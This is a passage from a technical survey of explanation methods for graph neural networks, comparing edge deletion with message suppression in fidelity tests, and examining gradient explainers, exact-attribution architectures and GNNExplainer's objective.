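Here $E$ is the set of edges, $m_{uv}$ is the message from $u$ to $v$, and $c_{uv}(E)$ is the coefficient that multiplies it, which may also depend on the node representations. They prove that deletion and suppression give identical outputs, for any graph, any weights and any set $U$ of removed edges, if every layer meets two conditions:

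1. Adding zero messages never changes the aggregate.
2. The coefficient of a surviving edge does not depend on which other edges exist.

The proof goes layer by layer. Neither intervention touches the node features, so both runs start from the same representations. If the representations agree before a layer, the messages agree too. Under deletion, $v$ aggregates the surviving messages with recomputed coefficients, which by condition 2 equal the old ones. Under suppression, $v$ aggregates the same messages with the old coefficients plus some zeros, which by condition 1 have no effect. The representations therefore agree after the layer as well, and so on up to the output. (The output must depend only on the final node representations, which is the usual case.)

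GIN sums its messages with a coefficient of 1, so it meets both conditions. GCN also sums its messages, but with a coefficient of $1/\sqrt{d_u d_v}$. Deleting an edge lowers the degree of both its endpoints, which raises the coefficient of every other edge at those two nodes. GATv2, a revision of GAT, has attention weights that sum to one over a neighbourhood. Deleting an edge makes the remaining weights grow to restore that sum, whereas a suppressed edge keeps its weight but contributes nothing.

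Mean aggregation fails condition 1 because a zero message still counts in the denominator. Max aggregation can also fail it, because the zero becomes the maximum if all the other messages are negative. *Differentiable graph-structured models for inverse design of lattice materials* (2023) uses a GNN with max aggregation, so it gives a masked edge the lowest value found on any edge to ensure that the masked edge never sets the maximum.

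The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, a layer that takes the mean over neighbours and multiplies it by the number of neighbours violates both, but it still computes a sum.

For a layer that adds up its messages, the gap between the two interventions at the first layer has a simple form:

$$\Delta_v = \sum_{(u,v)\in E\setminus U}\big[c_{uv}(E\setminus U) - c_{uv}(E)\big]\, m_{uv}$$

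The gap is the sum, over the surviving edges, of the change in each edge's coefficient times its message, because removed edges contribute nothing to either run. In the averaging model, the mean is a sum with coefficients of $1/4$, and deleting the gray edge raises the remaining ones to $1/3$. The gap is then $\tfrac{1}{12}(1+1-1) = 0.083$, the difference between 0.333 and 0.25. A large change in the coefficients can still produce a small gap, because positive and negative messages can cancel.

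Di Mauro and colleagues measured this gap for every possible set of removed edges on a small graph, using untrained models. The largest difference in a logit was 0.605 for GCN and 0.715 for GATv2. It was zero for GIN and for GraphSAGE with sum aggregation, but 0.410 for GraphSAGE with the same weights and mean aggregation. He, Mishne and colleagues assume sum aggregation in their theory of edge gradients and occlusion, so the distinction does not arise there, but it does for anyone who applies their results to a GCN.

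### The choice inside explainers and software

The designer of an explainer often has to choose an intervention before any tester does. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) multiplies the graph's adjacency matrix by the learned mask. Read literally, this would make a GCN recompute its degrees from the masked matrix. PyTorch Geometric, a widely used GNN library, instead implements the same explainer by applying edge masks to the messages inside each layer (Fey, Sunil and colleagues, 2025, *PyG 2.0*), which amounts to message suppression.

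The library's built-in fidelity score also suppresses messages. PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity* shows that the function passes the model the full list of edges with a mask, using the explanation's mask for Fid- and one minus that mask for Fid+. But PyTorch Geometric's *torch_geometric.explain* also describes how to extract the explanation, or everything outside it, as a separate graph. Running a GCN on that smaller graph is structural deletion. Two people using the same library, model and explanation could therefore report different values of Fid+.

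Some explainers use deletion because they test how changes to the graph affect the prediction. *CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2021) looks for the smallest set of edges whose deletion changes the predicted class. It recomputes node degrees from the remaining edges but always keeps each node's connection to itself, so that no node loses its own features.

Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, argue against deletion. A GNN trained on nodes with many neighbours can become unstable on nodes with few, so an edge may seem indispensable when the model needs it only for normalisation. The gray edge in the averaging model is an edge of this kind. Instead of dropping an edge, they replace its message with a learned constant vector $b$:

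$$\tilde m_{uv} = z_{uv}\, m_{uv} + (1 - z_{uv})\, b$$

where $z_{uv}$ is 1 for a kept edge and 0 for a masked one. This leaves the edge in place, as suppression does, but the replacement need not be zero.

Setting an edge's weight to zero does not always stop the edge from passing information. In GINE, a variant of GIN that can use edge features, the message is the neighbour's representation plus a transformed edge weight, so an edge with weight zero still delivers the neighbour's representation. Amara and colleagues use this to explain why models trained on softly weighted graphs can recover information that the weights were supposed to mask.

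### Scoring rankings under both interventions

Di Mauro and colleagues tested whether an explainer scores better when the evaluation uses the same intervention as the explainer. They used nine graph-classification datasets, four synthetic and five real, and three backbones (GIN, GCN and GATv2), and ran 22 of the 27 possible combinations. For each combination, they trained 40 models, with ten random seeds at each depth from two to five layers, and explained up to 50 test graphs per model.

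The explainer was Integrated Gradients, which accumulates the edge gradient as the edge weights go from 0 to 1. One version applies the weights before the model computes degrees or attention, which matches structural deletion. The other multiplies the finished messages by the weights, which matches suppression. The researchers ranked the edges with each version, then removed the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 50% of each ranking, once by deletion and once by suppression. They measured how far the logit of the predicted class fell, and the score is the area under the curve of that drop against the share of edges removed.

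Let $F_{SM}$ be the score of the ranking built with structural deletion ($S$) and tested with message suppression ($M$), and likewise for the other three pairs. Two differences show how much a ranking gains from a matching test, and their sum is the interaction:

$$C_S = F_{SS} - F_{MS}, \qquad C_M = F_{MM} - F_{SM}, \qquad D = C_S + C_M$$

If $D$ is positive, switching tests shifts the comparison towards the ranking built with the new test's intervention, though one ranking can still do better on both tests. If $C_S$ and $C_M$ are both positive, each ranking does better on the test that uses its own intervention.

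The GIN models served as a control, since the theory predicts no difference for them. Across all nine datasets, the largest gap between the two tests was about $10^{-5}$ on the logit, which is rounding error. On Tox21, a toxicity dataset, the models predicted the same class for nearly every molecule, so Di Mauro and colleagues excluded it from the main analysis. That left 11 combinations, eight with GCN and three with GATv2. The table also gives results from a second experiment with GNNExplainer.

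| Dataset | Backbone | Integrated Gradients: $C_S$ | Integrated Gradients: $C_M$ | GNNExplainer: $C_S$ | GNNExplainer: $C_M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 | 1.380 | −0.319 |
| BA-MultiShapes | GCN | 1.491 | 1.632 | −0.141 | −0.705 |
| SPMotif | GCN | 0.090 | 0.407 | 0.083 | −0.259 |
| Synth-Dist | GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 | −0.021 | 0.063 |
| MUTAG | GCN | 0.438 | 0.300 | 0.046 | 0.039 |
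| Mutagenicity | GCN | 0.892 | 0.222 | 0.380 | 0.031 |
| BACE | GCN | 0.484 | 0.353 | 0.230 | −0.021 |
| Reddit-Binary | GCN | 0.572 | 0.681 | 0.093 | −0.045 |
| MUTAG | GATv2 | 0.132 | 0.165 | 0.037 | 0.000 |
| Mutagenicity | GATv2 | 0.168 | 0.107 | 0.105 | 0.030 |
| BACE | GATv2 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.189 | 0.036 |

The curve covers half of the edges, so doubling a value gives the average difference in logits. For the GCN on Mutagenicity, a dataset of molecules, the deletion-based ranking lowered the logit by about 1.8 more than the other ranking when the test also used deletion. When the test used suppression, it lowered the logit by about 0.4 less.

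With Integrated Gradients, the interaction was positive in 10 of the 11 combinations, with all ten seeds giving the same sign in each. In nine of those ten, each ranking did better under its own intervention. In the tenth, Synth-Dist, where the task is to judge the distance between two planted patterns, the suppression-based ranking did better under both. On BA-2Motifs the interaction was not distinguishable from zero, and its sign changed with depth, from $+0.43$ with two layers to $-0.92$ with four.

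Unsurprisingly, a ranking does best on the test it was built for, so a comparison between an explainer that deletes edges and one that suppresses messages depends partly on which of the two operations the test uses.

The evidence for GNNExplainer is weaker. Each of its two versions did better under its own intervention in only four of the 11 combinations. Restarting the explainer on the same graph often produced quite different rankings, and in a pilot, training the mask for up to 1,600 steps instead of 100 did not reliably fix this. The choice of test still mattered when the ranking stayed the same. Di Mauro and colleagues scored each ranking from PyTorch Geometric's version under both suppression and deletion, and the two scores clearly differed in seven of the 11 combinations. Suppression gave the higher score in five and deletion in two.

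### Which output, and how much of the edge

The results above are for the logit of the predicted class, but a tester could also measure its probability or its margin, which compares the logit with those of all the other classes:

$$\text{margin} = z_c - \log\sum_{k\neq c} e^{z_k}$$

Suppose a model gives the predicted class a logit of 3 and the only other class a logit of 1. If removing some edges lowers both logits by 1, the predicted class's logit falls, but its margin over the other class and its probability stay the same. The probability is the logistic function of the margin, so on any one graph the two move in the same direction. Their averages over many graphs can still move in opposite directions, because the probability hardly changes when the margin is already large.

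This happened on BA-2Motifs, where the average interaction was $-0.542$ on the margin but $+0.043$ on the probability. The interaction was positive in 10 of the 11 combinations on the logit, 9 on the margin and 10 on the probability, but not always in the same ones.

The choice of output also affected a comparison of GNNExplainer with SubgraphX, an explainer that searches for a connected subgraph. On the Mutagenicity GCN, with explanations of equal size, deleting GNNExplainer's edges changed the predicted class 7 percentage points more often than deleting SubgraphX's. The two explainers did not differ clearly on the logit or the margin.

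GNNs treat an undirected edge as two directed ones, and most of the experiments ranked and removed these separately. Removing only one stops the messages from $u$ to $v$ but not those from $v$ to $u$, which has no obvious meaning for a chemical bond. When Di Mauro and colleagues added the scores of the two directed edges and removed both together, each ranking did better under its own intervention in all 11 combinations. The interaction on BA-2Motifs, which had been unclear, became positive (0.332).

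### What a fidelity report must specify

These experiments were all on graph classification, so the size of the effect in node classification is unknown. Only three combinations used GATv2, all on molecules, so the results can't separate the effect of attention from that of the data. Di Mauro and colleagues chose the logit as their main measure after discarding an earlier run but before seeing the results of the final one.

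Whether to delete an edge or suppress its message depends on the question. Deletion suits questions about the graph, such as what the model would predict if two accounts had never traded, while suppression suits questions about the computation, such as how much the message from one account contributed. Both can take the model outside its training distribution, since deletion can create impossible molecules and suppression can create internal states that never occurred in training.

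Reports of fidelity scores should therefore specify the intervention, the output measured (logit, margin or probability) and its class, and whether the tester removed edges in one direction or both. For a GIN with sum aggregation, the choice of intervention makes no difference. For a GCN or GAT, Di Mauro and colleagues recommend reporting the score under both interventions unless the question clearly requires one of them.

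## Gradient explainers

Measuring the effect of each edge by removing it takes one run of the model per edge. Gradient explainers estimate all of these effects at once. They run the model normally, then compute the derivative of one output with respect to every input using backpropagation, the algorithm also used in training neural networks. But a derivative describes the effect of a very small change to an input, and users usually want to know what would happen if the input were missing. Several variants of the method try to estimate the effect of removal more accurately.

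Most of these variants come from image classification. *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Baldassarre and Azizpour, 2019) applied two of them to GNNs. Pope and colleagues adapted several more that year, including Grad-CAM, according to the survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2022).

### The variants

Below, $f$ is the logit of the class being explained, $X$ holds the features of all nodes, and $x_{ui}$ is feature $i$ of node $u$. A ReLU is the function $\max(0, a)$, which many networks apply after each layer.

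| Variant | Score | Gives one score per | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad, or saliency | $\partial f / \partial x_{ui}$ | feature of a node | 1 |
| Grad × Input | $x_{ui}\, \partial f / \partial x_{ui}$ | feature of a node | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients (IG) | $(x_{ui}-x'_{ui}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(X' + t(X-X'))}{\partial x_{ui}}\,dt$ | feature of a node | one per step |
| SmoothGrad | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(X+\varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_{ui}}$ | feature of a node | $n$ |
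| Guided backpropagation, deconvolution | Grad, with a different rule at each ReLU | feature of a node | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | $\max\big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k h_{uk}\big)$ | node | 1 |
| Edge gradient | $\partial f / \partial \omega_{uv}$ at $\omega_{uv}=1$ | edge | 1 |

IG averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $X'$, often all zeros, to the real input. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over $n$ copies of the input, each with random noise $\varepsilon_k$ added. In Grad-CAM, $h_{uk}$ is entry $k$ of node $u$'s representation after the last message-passing layer, and the weights $\alpha_k$ come from gradients at that layer.

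### From features to nodes and edges

Each paper in the Cora citation graph gets 1,433 feature scores, which the user has to combine to rank papers. *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds up the signed scores. *WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026) adds up their absolute values, and Baldassarre and Azizpour add up their squares. For a node with feature scores of $+3$ and $-3$, the three methods give 0, 6 and 18. The signed sum makes this node look irrelevant, but the other two sums don't separate evidence for the class from evidence against it.

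An edge is either present or absent, so the output has no derivative with respect to it until the edge has a continuous weight. As Fey and colleagues describe, PyTorch Geometric uses its message masks as these weights and sets them all to 1, which leaves the output unchanged. Users can then run the gradient explainers in Captum, a general library for PyTorch, on edges as well as features. Because the masks act on messages, these gradients relate to suppressing an edge's messages, not to deleting the edge from the graph. Integrated gradients (IG) can also be applied to edges by raising their weights from 0 to 1.

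The edge gradient can also be split by layer. If the edge from $i$ to $j$ has a separate weight in layer $\ell$, He, Mishne and colleagues show that its gradient is a product of three factors. In a GNN with sum aggregation and no nonlinear functions, the product is

$$\frac{\partial z_v}{\partial \omega_{ij}^{(\ell)}} = r_j\, W^{(\ell)} x_i^{(\ell-1)}$$

where $z_v$ is the output at node $v$, $W^{(\ell)}$ is the layer's weight matrix, and $r_j$ is the derivative of $z_v$ with respect to the representation of $j$ after the layer. From right to left, the factors are the representation at $i$, its effect on $j$, and the effect of $j$ on the output. In such a GNN, this gradient is exactly the change in output from removing the edge in that layer, and removing several edges from the same layer changes the output by the sum of their scores.

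Using the same edge weight in every layer breaks this equality, even in a linear model. Suppose a message of value 1 travels from $v$ to $u$ and back to $v$ over an undirected edge with weight $\omega$. It contributes $\omega^2$ to the output. The derivative at $\omega = 1$ is 2, but removing the edge lowers the output by only 1.

In the one-layer model with two red neighbours, a blue one and a gray one, $z = \omega_1 + \omega_2 - \omega_3 + 0\cdot\omega_4$. The edge gradients are $+1$, $+1$, $-1$ and $0$. Deleting a red edge lowers $z$ from 1 to 0, deleting the blue edge raises it to 2, and deleting the gray edge leaves it unchanged, so each gradient equals $z$ before its edge is deleted minus $z$ after.

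The plain feature gradient is much less informative here. It gives all four neighbours a score of $+1$, because raising any neighbour's value by a small amount would raise the sum equally. Multiplying by the input gives $+1$, $+1$, $-1$ and $0$ again. Grad therefore measures the effect of a small change to a feature, while Grad × Input comes closer to measuring how much the feature's current value contributes. But Grad × Input always gives 0 to a feature whose value is 0, so it can never attribute a prediction to the absence of a word from a paper.

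Taking absolute values gives the blue edge the same score as the red ones. A user who keeps the top-scoring edge may keep the blue one, even though it is evidence against the prediction.

Gradient scores also depend on whether the probability or the logit is differentiated. The derivative of the probability is the derivative of the logit times $P(1-P)$, which is 0.197 in this example, whereas deleting a red edge lowers the probability by 0.231. At a logit of 10, $P(1-P)$ is about 0.00005, so every score is close to zero just because the model is confident. Gradients of the logit avoid this problem.

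### Saturation and redundancy

Gradients and deletions can disagree once the output levels off. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a node has at least one red neighbour and 0 otherwise. For a node with two red neighbours, the output with edge weights is

$$y = \min(1,\ \omega_1 + \omega_2).$$

The sum is 2, so it stays above 1 after a small change to either weight, and both edge gradients are 0. Deleting either edge alone also leaves the output at 1, but deleting both takes it to 0. The two edges jointly determine the output, yet each gets the same score as an edge that has no effect.

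This model can have both saturation, where the output is flat around the present input, and redundancy, where one part of the input can substitute for another. A node with a single red neighbour of value 3 has only saturation. The gradient of $y = \min(1, 3\omega)$ is 0 there, but deleting the edge reduces the output to 0, so occlusion identifies the edge. With two red neighbours, occlusion also fails because it removes only one edge at a time.

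IG gives each of the two red edges 0.5. It starts from a graph with both weights at 0 and raises them together, so that $\omega_1 = \omega_2 = t$ and the sum is $2t$. Each gradient is 1 until $t$ reaches 0.5 and 0 from then on, so each integral is 0.5. The scores add up to the full change in the output, a property known as completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Here $x$ is the input, $x'$ the baseline, and the sum runs over everything that receives a score.

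Completeness constrains only the sum of the scores. Scores of 1 and 0 would also satisfy it, and a path that raises $\omega_1$ to 1 before changing $\omega_2$ produces them. The equal split is a reasonable way to share credit between two interchangeable edges, but 0.5 is not the effect of removing one of them, because no deletion in this model changes the output by that amount.

IG can even credit an edge that never matters. Consider a red edge with weight $\omega_r$ and a gray edge with weight $\omega_g$ in

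$$y = \min\big(1,\ \omega_r(1+\omega_g)\big).$$

When every edge is either present or absent, $y$ is 1 with the red edge and 0 without it, whether or not the gray edge is present. But at partial weights, the gray edge increases the red edge's effect. Along the path $\omega_r = \omega_g = t$, it does so until $t(1+t) = 1$, at $t \approx 0.618$. IG gives 0.809 to the red edge and 0.191 to the gray edge, which add up to 1, as completeness requires.

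Matuszek and colleagues found both saturation and this kind of misplaced credit in GNNs for real molecules. They set the weights of 14 models by hand so that each model detects one chemical motif, so the correct explanation is known from the model itself. They gave each model two alternative final steps. One takes the maximum over the atoms. The other combines the atoms into an output that is exactly 1 if the motif is present and does not change when the input changes slightly. The table gives the mean AUROC over the 14 models. AUROC is the probability that a random atom in the motif scores higher than a random atom outside it, and chance is 0.5.

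| Final step | Grad | Grad × Input | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum over atoms | 0.972 | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| Capped at 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.999 |

With the capped output, Grad and Grad × Input gave every atom a score of 0, so they did no better than chance on any of the 14 models. The maximum causes a milder problem because it passes the gradient to only one copy of the motif. If the molecule contains two copies, the other gets no score.

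IG's average score is near-perfect, but it made some clear errors. For one motif, it misranked at least one atom in about 15% of molecules. In one molecule with another motif, IG ranked a carbon outside the motif above a nitrogen group inside it, although changing the carbon's features did not affect the prediction. The carbon raised activations inside the network when the whole molecule was partway between IG's baseline and the actual input, much as the gray edge does in the formula above.

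Matuszek and colleagues then deliberately made the problem worse by rebuilding one model with extra layers that pass redundant messages between neighbouring atoms without changing any prediction on real molecules. IG ranked every atom correctly in the original model but did so for only 7.6% of molecules in the new one. Two models can therefore make the same predictions and get different IG scores. These models have hand-set weights, which is unusual, and the researchers stress that their results show these failures are possible, not how often they occur in trained GNNs.

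### Baselines and integration steps

IG explains the difference in output between the input and a baseline, so its scores depend on the baseline. In the red, blue and gray model, a baseline of 0 for every neighbour gives IG scores of $+1$, $+1$, $-1$ and $0$. If the baseline is instead the average neighbour value, 0.25, the scores become $0.75$, $0.75$, $-1.25$ and $-0.25$. They add up to 0 because four average neighbours would also give $z = 1$. The gray neighbour now counts as evidence against red, which is correct when comparing it with an average neighbour. Reports of IG scores therefore have to state the baseline, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also recommends.

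Sometimes the data have a natural baseline. *GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber et al., 2026) explains a weather-forecasting GNN using the climatological mean of each variable as the baseline, so a positive score means that the current weather raised the forecast above the one for average conditions. In the hand-built models, setting an atom's features to zero has the same effect as removing the atom. Few trained GNNs have this property, and a molecule with all its features set to zero has atoms of no chemical element, unlike anything in their training data.

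*Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) calls ordinary IG on graphs "ill-posed" because no straight line exists between points of a discrete graph. It proposes accumulating gradients along the shortest paths between a base node and the node to explain. The term "ill-posed" seems too strong, since features are ordinary numbers and the integral over them exists. The problem is how to interpret the scores. When only the features vary, the edges stay fixed, so the scores do not compare the graph with one that lacks those edges. IG on edge weights does make that comparison, but it passes through graphs with fractional edges.

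Software approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. With the two red edges and five steps, at $t = 0.2, 0.4, \dots, 1$, the gradient is 1 at the first two steps and 0 at the other three. Each edge therefore gets 0.4 instead of 0.5, and the total falls 20% short. This shortfall, called the completeness gap, is a useful check on the numerical accuracy of IG.

Lucatelli and colleagues measured the gap on the 50 forecasts with the largest errors. Four steps recovered a median of 96% of the change in output, but the gap sometimes exceeded 5%, so they suggest eight steps where hardware allows. For two forecasts made during Hurricane Laura in 2020, 64 steps recovered 99.99% of the change and ranked the input variables almost the same as four steps did.

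The same study tested whether the scores identify inputs that affect the model's forecasts. Removing the inputs with the highest IG scores changed the forecasts more than removing inputs at random or in order of size. Grad × Input also did well, though it did poorly on the capped molecule models. This result and the small number of steps IG needed suggest that the weather model's gradients change little between the baseline and the input. For a model of this kind, IG has little advantage over Grad × Input except completeness, and Grad × Input needs less computation.

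### ReLUs and guided backpropagation

When a ReLU's input is negative, its output and gradient are both 0. Suppose a model computes $\max(0, \text{red} - \text{blue})$ for a node with one red and two blue neighbours. The value inside is $-1$, so all edge gradients are 0. Yet the blue edges cause the output of 0, since removing them would raise it to 1. IG from an empty graph also misses them, because the value inside the ReLU is negative all along the path. Its scores are all 0, and they satisfy completeness because the output is 0 at both ends.

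ReLUs also make gradients jump. In $\min(1, \omega_1+\omega_2)$, which two ReLUs can compute, the gradient drops from 1 to 0 as the sum passes 1, however small the step. Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, bound the change in the plain gradient by a constant times the change in the features:

$$\|\nabla_{x_{u'}} f - \nabla_{x_u} f\|_p \le \gamma\, \|x_{u'} - x_u\|_p$$

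Here $u'$ is a slightly changed copy of node $u$, and the constant $\gamma$ grows with the size of the model's weights. A bound of this form makes sense for smooth activation functions, but it can't hold across the jump in a ReLU's derivative.

SmoothGrad averages over such jumps. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists it as the remedy for gradients that vary rapidly, and recommends more integration steps for saturation. SmoothGrad does little about saturation unless the noise is large. With two red edges and noise of standard deviation 0.15 on each weight, the sum falls below 1 only about once in a million draws, so the scores stay at 0. Larger noise would reach the sloping part of the function, but the edge weights there would be far from those of any real graph.

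Guided backpropagation and deconvolution change how derivatives pass through a ReLU. Let $a$ be the ReLU's input and $g$ the derivative arriving from the layers above.

| Method | Derivative passed to the layer below |
|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | $g$ if $a > 0$, otherwise 0 |
| Deconvolution | $g$ if $g > 0$, otherwise 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | $g$ if $a > 0$ and $g > 0$, otherwise 0 |

Both altered rules discard negative derivatives, which concentrates the explanation on inputs that raise the output. In a model that computes $\max(0, \text{red}) - \max(0, \text{blue})$, a blue edge has an ordinary gradient of $-1$ but a score of 0 under guided backpropagation, so the explanation omits the evidence against the prediction. The altered scores are also not derivatives of the model, so results about gradients, such as their equality with occlusion in linear models, do not automatically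 apply to them.

A more serious doubt is whether guided backpropagation depends on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed testing this by replacing the trained weights with random ones and checking whether the explanation changes. For the linear function $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so new weights give a new explanation. But *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) reports that guided backpropagation's explanations of an image classifier did not change, no matter how many layers had random weights. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) concludes that the method essentially detects outlines.

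These experiments randomised the network from the top layer downwards. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2022) argues that this procedure leaves part of the model's behaviour intact, so we should expect some similarity between the explanations before and after randomisation. This objection is weaker once every layer has random weights.

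Lucatelli and colleagues ran the test on a GNN, applying IG and Grad × Input to the weather model after randomising all its weights at once with five different seeds. For both methods, the random models' scores resembled one another more than they resembled the trained model's scores, so both methods respond to the learned weights. The experiment did not include guided backpropagation. That method's failure on images may not carry over to graphs, which have no outlines to detect, but a similar failure is conceivable. Guided backpropagation removes negative derivatives, so contributions along different paths can no longer cancel, and a node's score could mainly reflect how many paths connect it to the prediction. Anyone who wants to use it on a GNN should first repeat the test on that model.

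### Grad-CAM and the last layer

Grad-CAM works with the node representations after the last message-passing layer instead of the input features. For a graph with $N$ nodes, it first computes how strongly each entry $k$ of those representations affects the output, averaged over nodes:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u} \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_{uk}}$$

The score of node $u$ is then the weighted sum of its own entries, $\sum_k \alpha_k h_{uk}$, with negative totals set to 0.

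By the last layer, a node's representation contains information from every node within $L$ hops, so a high score indicates where the evidence ended up, which may not be where it came from. Matuszek and colleagues designed one of the hand-built molecule models to mislead PGExplainer, which trains a small network to score edges from the final representations of their endpoints. The model detects a carbon atom with one hydrogen and a double bond to oxygen, and its last layer then moves the signal to the atoms next to that carbon. PGExplainer ranked all atoms correctly in only 5% of molecules. The study did not test Grad-CAM, but Grad-CAM depends on the same representations and should have the same difficulty.

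Grad-CAM suits graph classification better than node classification. When the model predicts the class of a single node $v$, the output usually depends on the last layer only through the representation of $v$, so $\alpha_k$ depends only on the gradient at $v$. Multiplying these weights by another node's representation measures how closely that node matches the features that raise the class score at $v$. A node with no path to $v$ can get a high score even though it can't affect the prediction.

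### Models built for exact attribution

Two designs from 2026 change the GNN itself so that its output splits exactly into contributions. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, replace each linear step and its ReLU with a B-cos transform. For an input vector $x$ and a weight vector $\hat w$ of length 1, it computes

$$\|x\|\,|c|^{B}\,\mathrm{sgn}(c) = \big(|c|^{B-1}\hat w\big)\cdot x, \qquad c = \cos(x, \hat w)$$

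where $B \ge 1$ controls how closely the input has to align with the weights to produce a large output. The right-hand form is a linear function of $x$ whose weights depend on $x$. Stacking such functions and adding up messages from neighbours preserves this form, so the whole GNN can be written as $f(x) = W(x)\,x$. The contribution of each feature is its entry in $W(x)$ times its value, and the contributions add up to the output without any integral or baseline path. One forward and one backward pass are enough.

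Groß and colleagues used the Jaccard index (the size of the overlap divided by the size of the union) to compare the top-ranked nodes with the motif that determines the label. They ran IG on an ordinary GIN of the same depth and width.

| Dataset | IG: Jaccard | B-cos: Jaccard | IG: time per graph | B-cos: time per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 0.54 | 0.84 | 61 ms | 0.6 ms |
| Di-Halo-Benzene (molecules) | 0.83 | 0.96 | 71 ms | 1.2 ms |
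| MNIST-75sp (digit images) | 0.63 | 0.91 | 78 ms | 0.9 ms |

These scores measure plausibility. They also come from explanations of two different models, so part of the gain may be because the B-cos model relies more on the motif. Groß and colleagues do not report Fid+ or Fid-, but argue that the explanations are faithful by construction because the contributions add up exactly to the output.

That argument has the same weakness as completeness. For example, a single B-cos unit with $B = 2$, weights $(1, 0)$ and input $(1, 1)$ outputs 0.707, and the decomposition gives 0.707 to the first feature and 0 to the second. But the second feature lowers the output, since setting it to 0 aligns the input with the weights and raises the output to 1. Grad × Input on the same unit gives 1.061 and $-0.354$, which also add up to 0.707 and have the right signs. An exact decomposition can miss a feature's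 effect, so B-cos GNNs still need deletion tests.

The effect on accuracy varies by dataset. With $B = 2$, the F1 score fell from 0.80 to 0.72 on NCI1 and from 0.79 to 0.73 on MolHIV, two molecule datasets. It did not change on a synthetic node-classification task and rose from 0.86 to 0.93 on MNIST-75sp. The exact decomposition also requires sum aggregation, and the explanation scores cover nodes and their features but not edges.

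The second design keeps IG and computes its integral exactly. IG along a straight line is a form of Aumann–Shapley attribution, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among continuous inputs. Feng and colleagues build a GIN, called PolyGIN, that contains only additions, linear maps and the activation $z + \theta z^2$, with learned $\theta$. Each block at most doubles the polynomial degree, so after $L$ blocks the logit has degree at most $2^L$ in the input features, and its derivative has degree at most $2^L - 1$.

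Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a classical way to compute integrals, is exact for polynomials of degree up to $2m-1$ with only $m$ well-chosen points. PolyGIN therefore needs $m = 2^{L-1}$ points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\sum_{k=1}^{m} c_k\, g_i(s_k)$$

where $g_i(s)$ is the derivative of the logit with respect to feature $i$ at the fraction $s$ of the way from the baseline to the input. The method prescribes the points $s_k$, which lie between 0 and 1, and the weights $c_k$, which add up to 1. With one block, the derivative along the path is a straight line, and its value at the midpoint equals its average. The four-block model in the experiments needs eight points, and with those eight the completeness gap fell to rounding error.

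PolyGIN's accuracy stayed close to an ordinary GIN's on five datasets, ranging from 0.9 percentage points lower on BA-Shapes to 0.7 higher on BACE. But training often took longer, with 800 passes through the data instead of 100 on Mutagenicity. The guarantee applies to logits and doesn't cover networks that use ReLUs, batch normalisation or softmax attention.

Feng and colleagues tested fidelity by replacing the features of masked nodes with those of other nodes in the same graph, leaving the edges in place and averaging over ten random replacements. Their method had higher Fid+ and lower Fid- than GNNExplainer, Grad-CAM, IG with 50 steps and two other explainers. They present this as a result for the model and the attribution method together, so it does not show how much exact integration contributed. A 50-step sum is often already close to the true integral, which leaves little room for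 exact integration alone to improve the results.

Computing the integral exactly removes numerical error, but the attributions still depend on the choice of baseline and path. The scores of 0.5 for each redundant red edge and 0.191 for the irrelevant gray edge were exact values of the integral, so numerical error did not cause them.

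## GNNExplainer and other learned masks

Where gradient explainers estimate the effect of removing an edge, occlusion, the simplest perturbation method, measures it. Its score for an edge is the drop in the output when that edge alone is deleted:

$$s_e = f_y(G) - f_y(G \setminus \{e\})$$

This is Fid+ for a single edge and a single prediction, so it is easy to interpret.

Occlusion misses redundant edges, such as the two red ones in the capped model from the previous section, $y = \min(1, \omega_1 + \omega_2)$. Deleting edges in pairs would reveal their importance, but a computation graph with 50 edges has 1,225 pairs and about $10^{15}$ subsets. Learned masks instead give each edge an adjustable weight and use gradient descent to search for a small set of edges that preserves the prediction.

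### The objective of GNNExplainer

Ying and colleagues look for a small subgraph $G_S$ with features $X_S$ that has the highest mutual information with the prediction $Y$:

$$\max_{G_S}\ \mathrm{MI}\big(Y, (G_S, X_S)\big) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S, X = X_S)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The model is fixed, so $H(Y)$ is the same for every subgraph, and maximising the difference means minimising the conditional entropy:

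$$H(Y \mid G_S, X_S) = -\sum_c P(c \mid G_S, X_S)\, \log P(c \mid G_S, X_S)$$

This entropy is low whenever the model is confident, even in the wrong class. In the small model, keeping only one red edge gives red a probability of 0.731, and keeping only the blue edge gives it 0.269. The entropy is 0.582 in both cases, so the objective doesn't distinguish evidence for the prediction from evidence against it.

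Ying and colleagues optimise a version that avoids this problem by using cross-entropy, $-\log P(y \mid G_S, X_S)$, where $y$ is the predicted class. The cross-entropy is 0.313 for the red edge and 1.313 for the blue edge. GNNExplainer is therefore a search for a sufficient explanation.

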